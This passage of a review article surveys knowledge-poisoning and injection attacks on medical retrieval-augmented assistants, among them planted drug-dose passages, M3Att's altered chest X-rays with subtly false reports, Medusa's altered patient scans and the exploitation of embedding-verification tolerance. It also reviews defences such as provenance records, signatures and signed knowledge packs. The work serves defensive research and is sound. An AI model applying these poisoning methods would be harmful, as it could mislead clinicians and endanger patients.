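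The researchers tested 108 configurations, using 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, three types of retriever and two models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. Raising k, the number of documents retrieved, from two to five increased the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points on average, because more planted documents could reach the model. Adding a second, clean database lowered the rate by 8.4 points, but planting the documents in both databases raised it by 11, which more than cancelled the benefit. The graph-based retriever lowered the rate by 6.4 points, less than half its effect on the direct attack in the team's earlier study.

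Pereira and colleagues also scored how visible the attack was in each document, and most of the text counted as normal. This is weak evidence that a reviewer would miss the attack, because the researchers designed the scoring system themselves and it gives most weight to open statements of the false claim, which this attack minimizes.

A maximum dose may be difficult to spread across several passages. At least one passage probably has to contain "80 mg" for the assistant to give that answer, and a pharmacist could search for the figure. A vaguer claim, such as that dalvoxine is safe in kidney disease, could emerge from several passages that each seem reasonable, and deleting one would leave the others in place.

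### What carries over to medicine

None of these four studies used medical questions. The closest medical evidence comes from *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), which added one planted passage to the end of the patient's record in each of 591 clinical questions from the US medical licensing examination. Two of the eight attacks instructed the model, and six tried to persuade it, for example by claiming expert support. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to one particular wrong option.

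On average, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2% with Llama-3.3-70B. Systems in which several AI agents discuss a case were not consistently safer, with attack success rates between 21.7% and 60.9%. All the agents read the same planted passage, so they tended to make the same mistake. Attacks also succeeded with MedGemma-27B, a model trained further on medical data. In a smaller test using that model, attacks on two of these multi-agent systems succeeded in 53.7% and 44.9% of cases.

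Persuasion was also harder to block. In one of the multi-agent systems, the best existing defences stopped both kinds of instruction, but a passage attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

In cases where the system had followed a false passage, the same model rejected the passage 84–89% of the time when asked separately to compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results. Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this finding. The defence would help less with dalvoxine, because a patient's record doesn't include a drug's maximum dose, so the model would have to know the limit already.

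So a single persuasive passage can change medical answers too, and the effect again varies between models. It is still unknown how well denials and false updates would work on questions about drugs or guidelines. False medical updates could be easier to believe, because guidelines do change, whereas many of the general questions concern facts that can't, such as who played a part in a 1995 film. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues expect their attack to weaken in specialised subjects, because the public language model that writes the planted document may lack specialist knowledge.

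### MPIB, a medical benchmark for injection

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,697 items built from medical exam questions and research questions about PubMed abstracts. Most items contain no attack and test whether a model stays useful. The attack is in the user's question in 644 items and in a retrieved document in 582.

The researchers made those 582 items by turning research questions into clinical decisions and pairing each with a false document. They used ten kinds of falsification, including raised doses, missing contraindications, invented citations and old advice presented as new. A language model scored the results and moved the weaker ones to a group of borderline items. Two physicians rated the clinical plausibility of 100 of the generated passages at an average of 4.19 out of 5.

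Most of the MPIB documents contain false evidence rather than commands, despite the benchmark's name. When Sakib and colleagues ran the documents through a filter that searches for injected instructions, it flagged none of them.

Every attacked item already includes the false document in the model's context. The results are therefore estimates of one part of the risk:

P(harm from a planted document) = P(document retrieved) × P(harm, if retrieved)

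Lee and colleagues checked retrieval and found that three retrievers consistently ranked the false document in the top three. But the retrievers searched pools of only ten documents, which is far easier than searching a hospital's whole collection.

#### Separating obedience from harm

An ordinary attack success rate can count an answer merely because it adopts the attacker's format, so MPIB grades each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). Answers graded 2 or higher, which could at least mislead, count as successful attacks, and those graded 3 or higher, which could cause serious harm, also count as clinical harm events.

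The two rates separate moderate from serious harm, but they don't measure whether the model followed the planted document. Both come from the same scale, and a misleading answer counts as a successful attack even if the error had nothing to do with that document.

#### Results

The main test covered 13 models, six of them developed for medicine, on 64 items with a planted document. Between 53% and 92% of answers were at least misleading, and between 2% and 64% were seriously harmful. The researchers also tried four simple defences. In one, they told the model to put its developer's instructions above retrieved text. In the other three, a small model removed commands from the user's question, the retrieved passages, or both. The table gives results for five of the models and leaves out the defence that cleaned only the question, since the question was harmless in these items.

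| Model | At least misleading, no defence | Serious harm, no defence | Serious harm, stricter instructions | Serious harm, cleaned passages | Serious harm, both kinds of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.1% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 56.2% | 26.6% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Meditron-70B | 81.2% | 53.1% | 48.4% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
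| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 64.1% |

No defence helped every model, and two defences made MMed-Llama worse. Cleaning the passages had a limited effect, as one would expect if most passages contain few commands to remove. A single item changes a score by 1.6 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

The absolute figures are also unreliable, because a language model graded the answers. Across the benchmark's attack tests, 27% of its grades were unreadable, and Lee and colleagues counted those answers as unsafe. Without that rule, MedGemma's rate of serious harm fell from 26.6% to 3.1%, and MMed-Llama's from 64.1% to 21.9%. When the attack was in the user's question, the main grader found serious harm in 50–88% of answers, depending on the model, while another grader found it in 0–38%.

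In July 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 64 items with planted documents. Neither gave a seriously harmful answer, and both refused about 80% of the time. But the grader rated 40.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 54.7% of Gemini's as at least misleading. For each model, the refusal rate and the misleading rate add up to more than 100%, so some refusals must also have been rated at least misleading.

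Sakib and colleagues later ran all 582 items on Qwen3.8-27B with a different grader, which rated 28.9% of the answers as at least misleading. Adding a warning about injected text to the prompt left the rate almost unchanged, at 30.1%.

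## Poisoning collections of medical images and reports

Some assistants retrieve scans as well as text. For example, a radiologist submits a new chest X-ray, the retriever finds similar X-rays from earlier patients, and the model drafts a report from the reports stored with them. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that drafts the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report. The system embeds both the stored X-rays and their impressions. Ranking past cases by the two together worked better than by image alone.

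The knowledge base of such an assistant consists of image-report pairs. An attacker can use the image to get a pair retrieved and the report to mislead the model, whereas with the planted dalvoxine page, the attacker has to use the text for both.

### Why chest X-rays are hard to tell apart

The embeddings of chest X-rays lie closer together than those of ordinary photographs, which differ in subject, angle and background. Chest X-rays all show the same organs from nearly the same position, and the disease may take up only a small part of the picture.

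Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect without an attacker in *When Retrieval Hurts*. They took 100 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with reports, and searched 400 others for similar cases using the medical embedding model BiomedCLIP. The best match always had a similarity between 0.860 and 0.979, so almost every X-ray looked like a good match. Of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, 24 had at least one abnormal case among their top three matches.

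The team then gave the retrieved reports to LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model. In 76% of cases, its draft contained a finding that was in a retrieved report but not in the patient's real one. Chance overlap would account for only 18%. The model also copied whole phrases, including descriptions of another patient's catheter and missing breast. Average similarity was nearly the same whether the draft picked up a false finding (0.944) or not (0.941), so it didn't help identify the harmful matches.

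Retrieval still doubled the model's overall score for clinical findings, from 0.20 to 0.40, because the model did so badly with the image alone. A larger collection and a better model would probably reduce these mistakes.

Ordinary embedding models also don't show how uncertain a match is. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) explains that several similar X-rays may fit the same report, but these models represent each image as a single point.

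An image doesn't have to show a body to get a high similarity score. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) altered a tiny fraction of the colour values in blank images to match particular radiology reports. In BiomedCLIP, these images had an average similarity of 0.51 to the reports, compared with 0.41 for the patients' real X-rays. Software that checks only the score would accept such an image, although anyone who looked at it would reject it.

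### M3Att

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested rerankers, designed an attack called M3Att that exploits this crowding. They presented it in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026.

An M3Att attacker knows roughly what kinds of images the knowledge base contains, but not the questions. Because medical images form a limited number of groups, the attacker can work out the typical embedding of each group and slightly alter real scans to move their embeddings towards it. A new patient's scan that the attacker has never seen will probably still fall in one of these groups, so it may retrieve an altered scan. In one example, the alteration raised the share of questions that retrieved a planted image among the top five from 0.01% to 5%.

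The paper describes the alterations as imperceptible, but it reports no test in which radiologists looked for them.

#### Clinical ambiguity

The altered scan comes with a false report. Yang and colleagues argue that models often reject or correct blatant medical errors, so the false report has to be one a competent doctor might have written. Radiology leaves plenty of room for this because doctors can disagree about how severe a finding is, which of several similar-looking diseases explains it, or how soon the patient needs another scan. M3Att changes reports on these three points and keeps the rest of each report consistent with the change.

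Anyone can check the 80 mg figure in the dalvoxine case against the current guideline, but no reference work records how severe the shadow on one patient's X-ray was. The only evidence against the false report is the scan itself, and a model that reads scans well enough to detect the error would benefit less from the report.

The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly because the researchers did not compare subtle errors with blatant ones. Performance recovered when they replaced the false reports with the original ones, which shows that the false text matters.

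### What M3Att did to the answers

Yang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med, a small medical model. They used two collections of chest X-rays with reports (IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR) and three of tissue images (CRC100k, MHIST and PCam). They poisoned fewer than 1% of the entries in each knowledge base and gave the model only the top-ranked entry.

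The table shows the results with CLIP, a widely used general-purpose retriever. Lower scores after poisoning mean a stronger attack.

| Task | GPT-4o: no retrieval | GPT-4o: clean | GPT-4o: poisoned | GPT-5: no retrieval | GPT-5: clean | GPT-5: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, IU-XRay | 67.4 | 89.6 | 77.9 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| True or false, MIMIC-CXR | 24.0 | 37.8 | 36.8 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 |
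| Multiple choice, IU-XRay | 87.4 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 94.2 | 84.3 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 58.0 | 69.6 | 60.0 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| Factual consistency of reports, IU-XRay | 8.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 76.9 |
| Factual consistency of reports, MIMIC-CXR | 18.9 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Tissue type, CRC100k | 46.7 | 93.3 | 78.4 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 77.4 |
| Tissue diagnosis, MHIST | 12.1 | 70.2 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.9 |
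| Tumour detection, PCam | 0.0 | 66.6 | 50.0 | 13.1 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

Except for the two rows on reports, these figures are not ordinary percentages of correct answers. Yang and colleagues rescaled them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

rescaled score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right, and the scores are adjusted for this. GPT-4o's drop from 89.6 to 77.9 on IU-XRay corresponds to a drop in ordinary accuracy from about 95% to 89%. That is still better than its 84% without retrieval, but the number of wrong answers roughly doubled. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, its ordinary accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

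Performance fell most on tissue images. GPT-4o lost about 31 rescaled points on MHIST and 15 on CRC100k, but it still did much better than without retrieval. On multiple-choice questions about MIMIC-CXR, however, GPT-5 did worse with the poisoned knowledge base than without one. Performance fell by an average of 8.78% across all the tests.

The clean scores are averages across retrievers, which distorts some comparisons. For example, GPT-4o's reports on MIMIC-CXR appear to become slightly more accurate after poisoning, and Gemini's true-or-false score on IU-XRay appears to rise from 72.6 to 76.1. A separate test with the SigLIP retriever gives a fairer comparison because it has its own clean scores. In that test, GPT-4o's true-or-false score fell from 95.9 to 89.1 on IU-XRay and from 31.7 to 27.8 on MIMIC-CXR, while GPT-5's score on IU-XRay barely changed (91.8 to 91.0).

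#### When the planted entry came first

The overall effect was modest partly because most questions didn't retrieve a planted entry. On IU-XRay with CLIP, one ranked first for 32.6% of questions. Counting only questions that retrieved a planted entry, GPT-4o's true-or-false score was 61.5, below its score without retrieval. Combining that with the clean score for the other questions gives

0.326 × 61.5 + 0.674 × 89.6 ≈ 80.4

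which is close to the measured 77.9. The estimate is rough because the study gives no clean score for the same subset of questions. On CRC100k, GPT-4o did no better than guessing when it received a planted entry, although it scored 46.7 without retrieval.

At least one planted entry was among the top five for 75.9% of questions, but the published accuracy figures don't cover an assistant that uses five past cases. In a test on everyday photographs, *Vis-Poison* (2026) found that giving the model three images instead of one lowered the success rate of altered images only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

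### How the filters fared

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on IU-XRay with CLIP. Three remove suspicious entries before any search, and four act on the search results. The table shows how often at least one planted entry was still retrieved.

| Filter | What it removes | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.6% | 75.9% |
| Image clustering | Images in unusually dense or sparse groups | 30.9% | 72.9% |
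| Text clustering | Reports in unusually dense or sparse groups | 33.3% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | Pairs whose image and report embeddings match poorly | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | 30.7% | 74.1% |
| Anomaly detection | Results unlike the other results | 29.6% | 74.1% |
| High-score limit | Results with suspiciously high similarity | 25.2% | 70.4% |
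| Low-score limit | Results with low similarity | 32.6% | 73.2% |

Most of the filters had almost no effect because they look for unusual entries, while M3Att makes images more typical and keeps the reports fluent. The consistency check cut retrieval of poisoned entries in the top five by 18 percentage points, though it had a much smaller effect on how often they ranked first. The paper's conclusion that the attack is robust to all the filters is therefore too sweeping for this check. The study doesn't report how many genuine entries each filter removed, so a hospital can't tell how many it would lose in exchange for that improvement.

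Human reviewers also struggled to find false reports. Two doctoral candidates in medicine searched pools of 200 reports. Their average F1, a score that penalises both missed reports and false alarms, was 0.09 when two reports were false and 0.49 when 20 were. The score of 0.09 may understate their ability, because F1 falls sharply when few reports are false. Someone who found one of the two false reports and wrongly flagged 20 others would score 0.09. The reviewers judged the texts, so the result is weak evidence of how well a radiologist with the scan open would do.

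### MedThreatRAG

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, simulated a hospital system that accepts periodic updates from users or automated feeds. Their framework, MedThreatRAG, adds false reports, synthetic X-rays, or pairs in which the image and the report contradict each other. The attacker can't edit the existing knowledge base, but can add new image-report pairs through an update.

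The researchers tested two older models on questions about IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR, with 15% and 35% poisoning. These are the F1 scores for LLaVA-Med-1.5:

| Knowledge base | IU-XRay | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.0 | 88.4 |
| Clean | 79.0 | 91.5 |
| False text, 15% | 60.4 | 92.6 |
| False text, 35% | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| False images, 15% | 71.1 | 85.8 |
| False images, 35% | 67.2 | 84.2 |
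| Text and images, 15% | 59.3 | 81.0 |
| Text and images, 35% | 51.4 | 74.9 |

Zuo and colleagues emphasise the danger of combining false text with false images. The MIMIC-CXR results support this, since the combined attack did much more damage than false text or false images alone. With 15% poisoning, false text alone slightly raised the score on that dataset. On IU-XRay, however, false text did nearly all the damage.

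These amounts are implausibly large for a hidden attack. The paper calls 35% a minimal level, but if this is the share of the knowledge base, an attacker would have to add about 54,000 false pairs to a collection of 100,000 genuine ones. The paper also concludes that a single false entry can steer the answers, but its published results cover only 15% and 35%. M3Att had a smaller effect but used under 1%, a more plausible amount for an attacker trying to avoid notice.

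### Medusa

In *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters the X-ray that the user submits. Every stored report is genuine, but the altered image retrieves reports about the wrong disease. This attack is often grouped with the previous two, but it isn't knowledge-base poisoning. Deleting entries from the knowledge base wouldn't help, and other patients' results are unaffected.

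The team altered 100 X-rays that the system had correctly judged normal, and counted an attack as successful if the system then reported pneumonia. The attacker had no access to the system's own retriever and prepared the images on other models. With LLaVA-Med writing the reports, success depended heavily on the retriever:

| Retriever | Smallest alteration tested | Largest alteration tested |
|---|---|---|
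| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 99% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48% | 93% |
| MONET | 14% | 87% |

The abstract gives an average success rate of over 90%, which is true for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med at the largest alteration. At that level, the average across both models and both diseases tested (pneumonia and edema, or fluid in the lungs) was about 85%. The attack was also easier because half of the reports in the knowledge base described the disease in question. Four methods of cleaning the submitted image left success rates of 39–57%.

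### How realistic is the attacker's access?

*FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth attack, which assumes that the attacker can upload only images and that the system writes the captions. In tests on general questions about photographs, the attack turned 77.6% of correct answers into wrong ones when the attacker knew the exact question, and 51.6% when one set of images targeted a whole category of questions. The captions correctly described the uploaded images, but the images were irrelevant to the question, so checking that image and text agree would detect little.

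| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| M3Att | A few image-report pairs | A way to add pairs, a sample of similar images, and the retriever or its similarity scores |
| MedThreatRAG | Many image-report pairs | A way into the updates, and no limit on volume |
| FAIRP | Images only | A way to upload images, the target questions, and the inner workings of the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model |
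| Medusa | The user's own scan | Control of that scan, and models similar to the system's retriever |

M3Att makes reasonable assumptions about what an attacker knows. Public collections contain plenty of chest X-rays, and an attacker can download CLIP and study a private copy. But if a hospital used its own retriever, even the version of M3Att that doesn't require knowledge of the retriever's inner workings would need many similarity scores from it, which there is no reason for a clinical assistant to show users.

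Getting the poisoned image-report pairs into the collection is harder, because scanners and radiologists fill a hospital's image archive and an outsider can't simply upload to it. A collection that a vendor assembles from many hospitals would be easier to get into. MedThreatRAG's method of adding pairs through updates is realistic for such a collection, though it adds an unrealistic number of them.

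Medusa requires no access to the knowledge base, and its attacker has the clearest motive. Shang and colleagues suggest that someone could fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis to claim compensation or an insurance payment. A patient could alter an X-ray file before sending it to an online service. Altering a scan would be much harder in a hospital, where it normally goes straight from the machine to the archive.

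There may also be few such assistants to attack so far. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review of AI for tissue images, describes similar-case retrieval and report drafting as early-stage, with mostly retrospective studies and limited evidence from clinical practice.

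## Recording and authenticating where each passage came from

Filters that search for unusual entries do badly against planted material that looks typical, as the M3Att results on X-rays showed. A maintainer can instead check where each entry came from. The dalvoxine passages that give 40 mg and 80 mg read equally well, but only one of them comes from the committee's current edition. The assistant can use that fact only if someone recorded the source when the passage entered the knowledge base and nobody has tampered with the record since.

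The survey by Xu and colleagues covers four knowledge-base defences. Two control or record what enters the collection, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages that led to it.

### What a provenance record holds

Provenance is the record of where a passage came from, who published it and how it has changed. For the current dalvoxine limit, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
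|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The guideline committee | Checking that the source exists and suits the purpose |
| Identifier | The guideline's catalogue number and the section with the dose | Finding the original and any notice about it |
| Version and status | Third edition, current, replaces the second | Excluding replaced text |
| Dates | Publication, next review, last check of the status | Spotting text that may be out of date |
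| Licence | Local storage allowed until a stated date | Knowing whether the hospital may keep and display the text |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the original file and of the passage | Detecting changes |
| Ingestion history | Who loaded the file, from where, and who approved it | Tracing how an error got in |
| Edit history | Each correction, with its date, author and the earlier text | Reconstructing what the assistant had on a given day |

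The date of the last status check is easy to forget. The old edition was also marked "current" when the hospital loaded it, and that label became false the day the committee halved the limit. Version and status are probably the most useful details to record, since similar labels worked well in Gracia's test of corrected laws.

Maintainers can record a passage's history using PROV, an existing general model published by the web standards body W3C. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a design that uses PROV to track medical data between institutions. The article also mentions DVC, a tool that labels successive versions of a dataset much as programmers label versions of their code.

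### Hashes, signatures and logs

Someone who can alter a passage can often alter its record too. Three cryptographic tools make such changes visible.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text or file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input into 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing "40 mg" to "80 mg" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. A hospital that keeps the hash of the dalvoxine paragraph can recompute it a year later to check whether any character has changed. Even an extra space changes the hash and causes a false alarm. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes a scheme that converts accented letters and other special characters to one standard form before hashing, because different programs may encode the same letter differently.

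Hashes alone don't stop an attacker who replaces both the paragraph and its stored hash. Digital signatures do. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the text)

Verify(public key, hash of the text, signature) = valid or invalid

An attacker can't produce a valid signature for altered text without the publisher's private key. The hospital needs to get the public key from a reliable source, or an attacker could supply a false key along with the false text. To avoid signing thousands of files separately, a publisher can list their hashes in one file, called a manifest, and sign that.

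The third tool is an append-only log, to which software can add entries but not change or remove them. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits the fifth entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the sixth. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so someone else needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. Blockchains solve this by keeping copies of the log on many computers. In a permissioned ledger, only approved organisations hold copies.

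All three tools work on characters and ignore what the text means. They treat "40 mg" and "80 mg" alike.

### A framework for auditable clinical answers

Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, combine provenance records and logs in a design for hospitals. They want to trace every claim in an answer to an authoritative source and to keep a log that lets an auditor reconstruct how the system produced the answer.

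The knowledge base in their design includes clinical guidelines, drug interaction databases, PubMed abstracts and peer-reviewed textbooks. Curators tag each item with its authors, date, type of source and strength of evidence on the GRADE scale. For guidelines, they also record the exact section and version. They flag studies whose participants represent the population poorly. Every update goes into the log, so an auditor can see what the knowledge base contained when a particular doctor asked a question.

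To show how the system would answer a question, Alu and Oluwadare describe a doctor who asks for the fluid protocol for a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure.

1. The software matches "low blood pressure" to "hypotension" in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, so that different wordings lead to the same sources.
2. It searches by meaning and by keyword and keeps only passages with a high relevance score. Here it finds the guideline of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group.
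3. The model writes a recommendation from the retrieved text and attaches a reference to each claim. The reference includes the guideline's year, the recommendation's number and its grade.
4. A second model checks that the cited text supports the answer before the doctor sees it.
5. The software writes a log entry with the time, the user, the question, hashes of the patient data it used, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the sentences behind each claim and the identifier of the answer. The hospital stores the full entry and sends only its hash to a permissioned ledger.

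The provenance fields that Alu and Oluwadare name don't include a hash of the passage. Without one, an intruder could change 40 to 80 in the stored dalvoxine guideline, and the log would be an authentic record of what the assistant read but wouldn't reveal the change.

The sample answer also contains a mistake that the scheme wouldn't catch. It presents 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight as a strong recommendation from the campaign's 2021 guideline. The 2016 edition graded it strong, but the 2021 edition downgraded it to weak. A ledger would preserve the incorrect label.

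Alu and Oluwadare state that they have not built or tested any of this, and their sepsis "simulation" is a written walk-through. They plan to start with benchmark tests that count invented and unsupported citations with and without the verification step. A study with 50–60 clinicians would then compare the framework with an ordinary RAG tool and with no AI, and further work would check whether decisions follow guidelines and doses are correct. Until then, the ledger's response time of under a second and the claim that the design ensures source verification are both expectations.

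The argument for that claim is that every answer includes references. But *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that passages an answer doesn't cite can still shape it, even when every document is authentic and every citation is real. Alu and Oluwadare also concede that their system would be only as reliable as its knowledge base, and that licensing, updating and reconciling conflicting guidelines would be a "monumental task".

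### Signed knowledge packs

A working test of signed sources comes from outside medicine. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, studied assistants that run without an internet connection and receive their knowledge in packs. A pack contains documents, their embeddings and a signed manifest of hashes. A remote clinic might load one from a memory stick, and a vendor's guideline feed to hospitals could work in much the same way. The researchers used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer, with 950 Wikipedia passages. (Both work for a company that develops software in this field.)

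A valid signature and matching hashes show that an authorised publisher signed the pack and that nobody has changed it since. They don't show that the pack is current. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore added a version number that must always rise, an expiry date, the name of the embedding model and the identifier of the signing key. They then presented the device with a valid update, nine faulty packs and one pack with false content:

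| Pack | Signature and hashes only | With the added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid update | Accepted | Accepted |
| Altered passage, unknown signer, or index from another build (3 packs) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Older version, or the current version issued again (2 packs) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Made for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a withdrawn key (2 packs) | Accepted | Rejected |
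| Correctly signed, with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

The added checks took almost no extra time, and the whole verification took about 4.5 milliseconds. But the checks were easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted, but when it checked whether the publisher had withdrawn a key, it looked up only the one named in the manifest. An attacker could therefore sign with a withdrawn key, name the valid one in the manifest, and pass verification. The researchers found the flaw during review, fixed it and repeated the tests.

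The version number applies to the whole pack. It would stop a hospital from reinstalling last year's pack, but this year's pack could still contain the old dalvoxine guideline if the publisher forgot to remove it. The hospital also can't tell from the version number whether someone is withholding newer packs. The expiry date helps with that, as long as the device's clock is right.

#### A valid signature on false text

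For the pack with false content, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly. They wrote five short false passages for each, following PoisonedRAG, and signed the new pack with the publisher's valid key. It passed every check on the pack. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The assistant gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave another answer to one.

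Two later checks didn't help much. One blocks an answer when the best passage matches the question poorly, but the planted passages repeated the question, so their average score was 0.80 against a threshold of 0.50. The other compares the answer with the retrieved text, and it stopped only one of the 14 planted answers because the text did support them. The attack was large, with 150 false passages that increased the collection by about 16%, and the study doesn't show how few would have been enough. However, the number of false passages doesn't affect whether their signatures are valid. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers have to check the content before they sign it.

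*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar limit in an assistant for building regulations. The assistant used retrieved passages and a graph, which is a network of descriptions that software had extracted from the documents. Excluding every document whose hash was not in a manifest blocked all false passages, but some attacks still succeeded through the graph descriptions. A manifest therefore has to cover everything that software derives from a document as well as the document itself.

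The manifest also gave no way to distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, just as a model can't distinguish a false dalvoxine update from a real one. Someone has to judge each new document before it enters the knowledge base. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes that a committee of experts do this and record its endorsements on a blockchain.

### When an embedding doesn't match its text

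Knowledge packs usually include ready-made embeddings because small devices compute them slowly. The Raspberry Pi took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. The publisher's signature covers the embeddings, but it doesn't show that they were computed from the accompanying text. A dishonest employee with the signing key could take a harmless paragraph and attach an embedding that makes the assistant retrieve it whenever a doctor asks about dalvoxine. A reviewer wouldn't detect this by reading the passages, because only the embedding is wrong.

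A verifier can recompute each embedding from its text and compare the two, but different computers round numbers differently, so even an unaltered embedding rarely matches to the last digit. The differences become much larger when a device uses low-precision arithmetic to save time. A verifier may therefore accept embeddings that are close but not identical. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) worked out how much room this tolerance leaves for tampering.

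#### The margin law

Retrievers that compare embeddings by cosine rank passages by their angle to the question, with the smallest angle first. Let θ_g be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the closest wrong passage. If the correct passage ranks first, its lead is the margin:

m = θ_c − θ_g

Now suppose the verifier accepts any embedding within an angle α of the honest one. Software normally expresses this as a minimum cosine τ, so α = arccos τ. The attacker's best move is to turn the wrong passage's embedding straight towards the question by the full α, which reduces its angle to θ_c − α. The wrong passage then ranks first if

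θ_c − α < θ_g, or equivalently m < α

An attacker can therefore take over exactly those questions whose margin is smaller than the tolerance:

hijack rate = questions with m < arccos τ / all questions for which the correct passage ranked first

Suppose the correct dalvoxine passage is at 41° to the doctor's question and a passage about another drug is at 46°, a margin of 5°. A minimum cosine of 0.999 allows the wrong passage's embedding to rotate by up to 2.6°, which could bring it to 43.4°, still in second place. A minimum of 0.99 allows 8.1°, which could bring it to 37.9°, ahead of the correct passage. The gap between first and second place is often smaller than 8.1°, so a minimum of 0.99 is less strict than it sounds.

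Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the margins for more than 3,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models. The median margin was 5.2° with one model and 7.4° with the other.

| Minimum cosine | Angle allowed | Hijack rate, BGE-M3 | Hijack rate, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (rounding differences between two types of processor) | 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
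| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 (low-precision arithmetic) | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% |

The last row uses the tolerance that accepted nearly all honest embeddings from a low-precision version of MiniLM. These rates are for an attacker who knows the exact question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage succeeded less often, 2–5% of the time at a minimum of 0.999 and 44–81% at 0.904.

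The law measures exposure rather than harm, since the closest wrong passage may be nearly identical to the correct one, in which case swapping them does no damage. A hospital could use the law to calculate its own exposure from its collection and a list of past questions, without running an attack.

#### Two attacks

The researchers also attacked the assistant on the Raspberry Pi, using 100 Wikipedia questions. They added a note stating that the requested information was not available, and gave it an embedding that placed it as high in the results as the verifier's tolerance allowed. With the low-precision tolerance, the note reached the top three results for 94% of the questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39. With a minimum cosine of 0.999, it reached the top three for only 2%, and accuracy barely changed. Moving a particular irrelevant passage to the top is much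 harder than promoting the runner-up, so the margin law's rates would overstate how often this kind of attack succeeds.

Nearly all the lost answers became refusals, which rose from 0.13 to 0.50, while the share of wrong answers stayed at about 0.11, as expected from a note saying that the information is missing. A doctor who gets no answer about dalvoxine can look it up elsewhere, so this result is less alarming than a similar fall caused by false doses.

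The second attack was on compressed storage. Vector databases often save space by storing a short code for each embedding, but the software can rebuild only an approximation from that code. The researchers attacked a compression method called product quantisation, in which the rebuilt embedding differed from the original by up to 38°. An auditor who compares the rebuilt embedding with a freshly computed one has to tolerate that difference, or legitimate entries will fail the check.

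Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built such an index from 57,638 finance documents and altered the code of one document for each of 60 questions. Every altered code passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for 15 questions (25%). According to the margin law, almost every question was exposed, but the attacker could choose only from the codes that the format allows.

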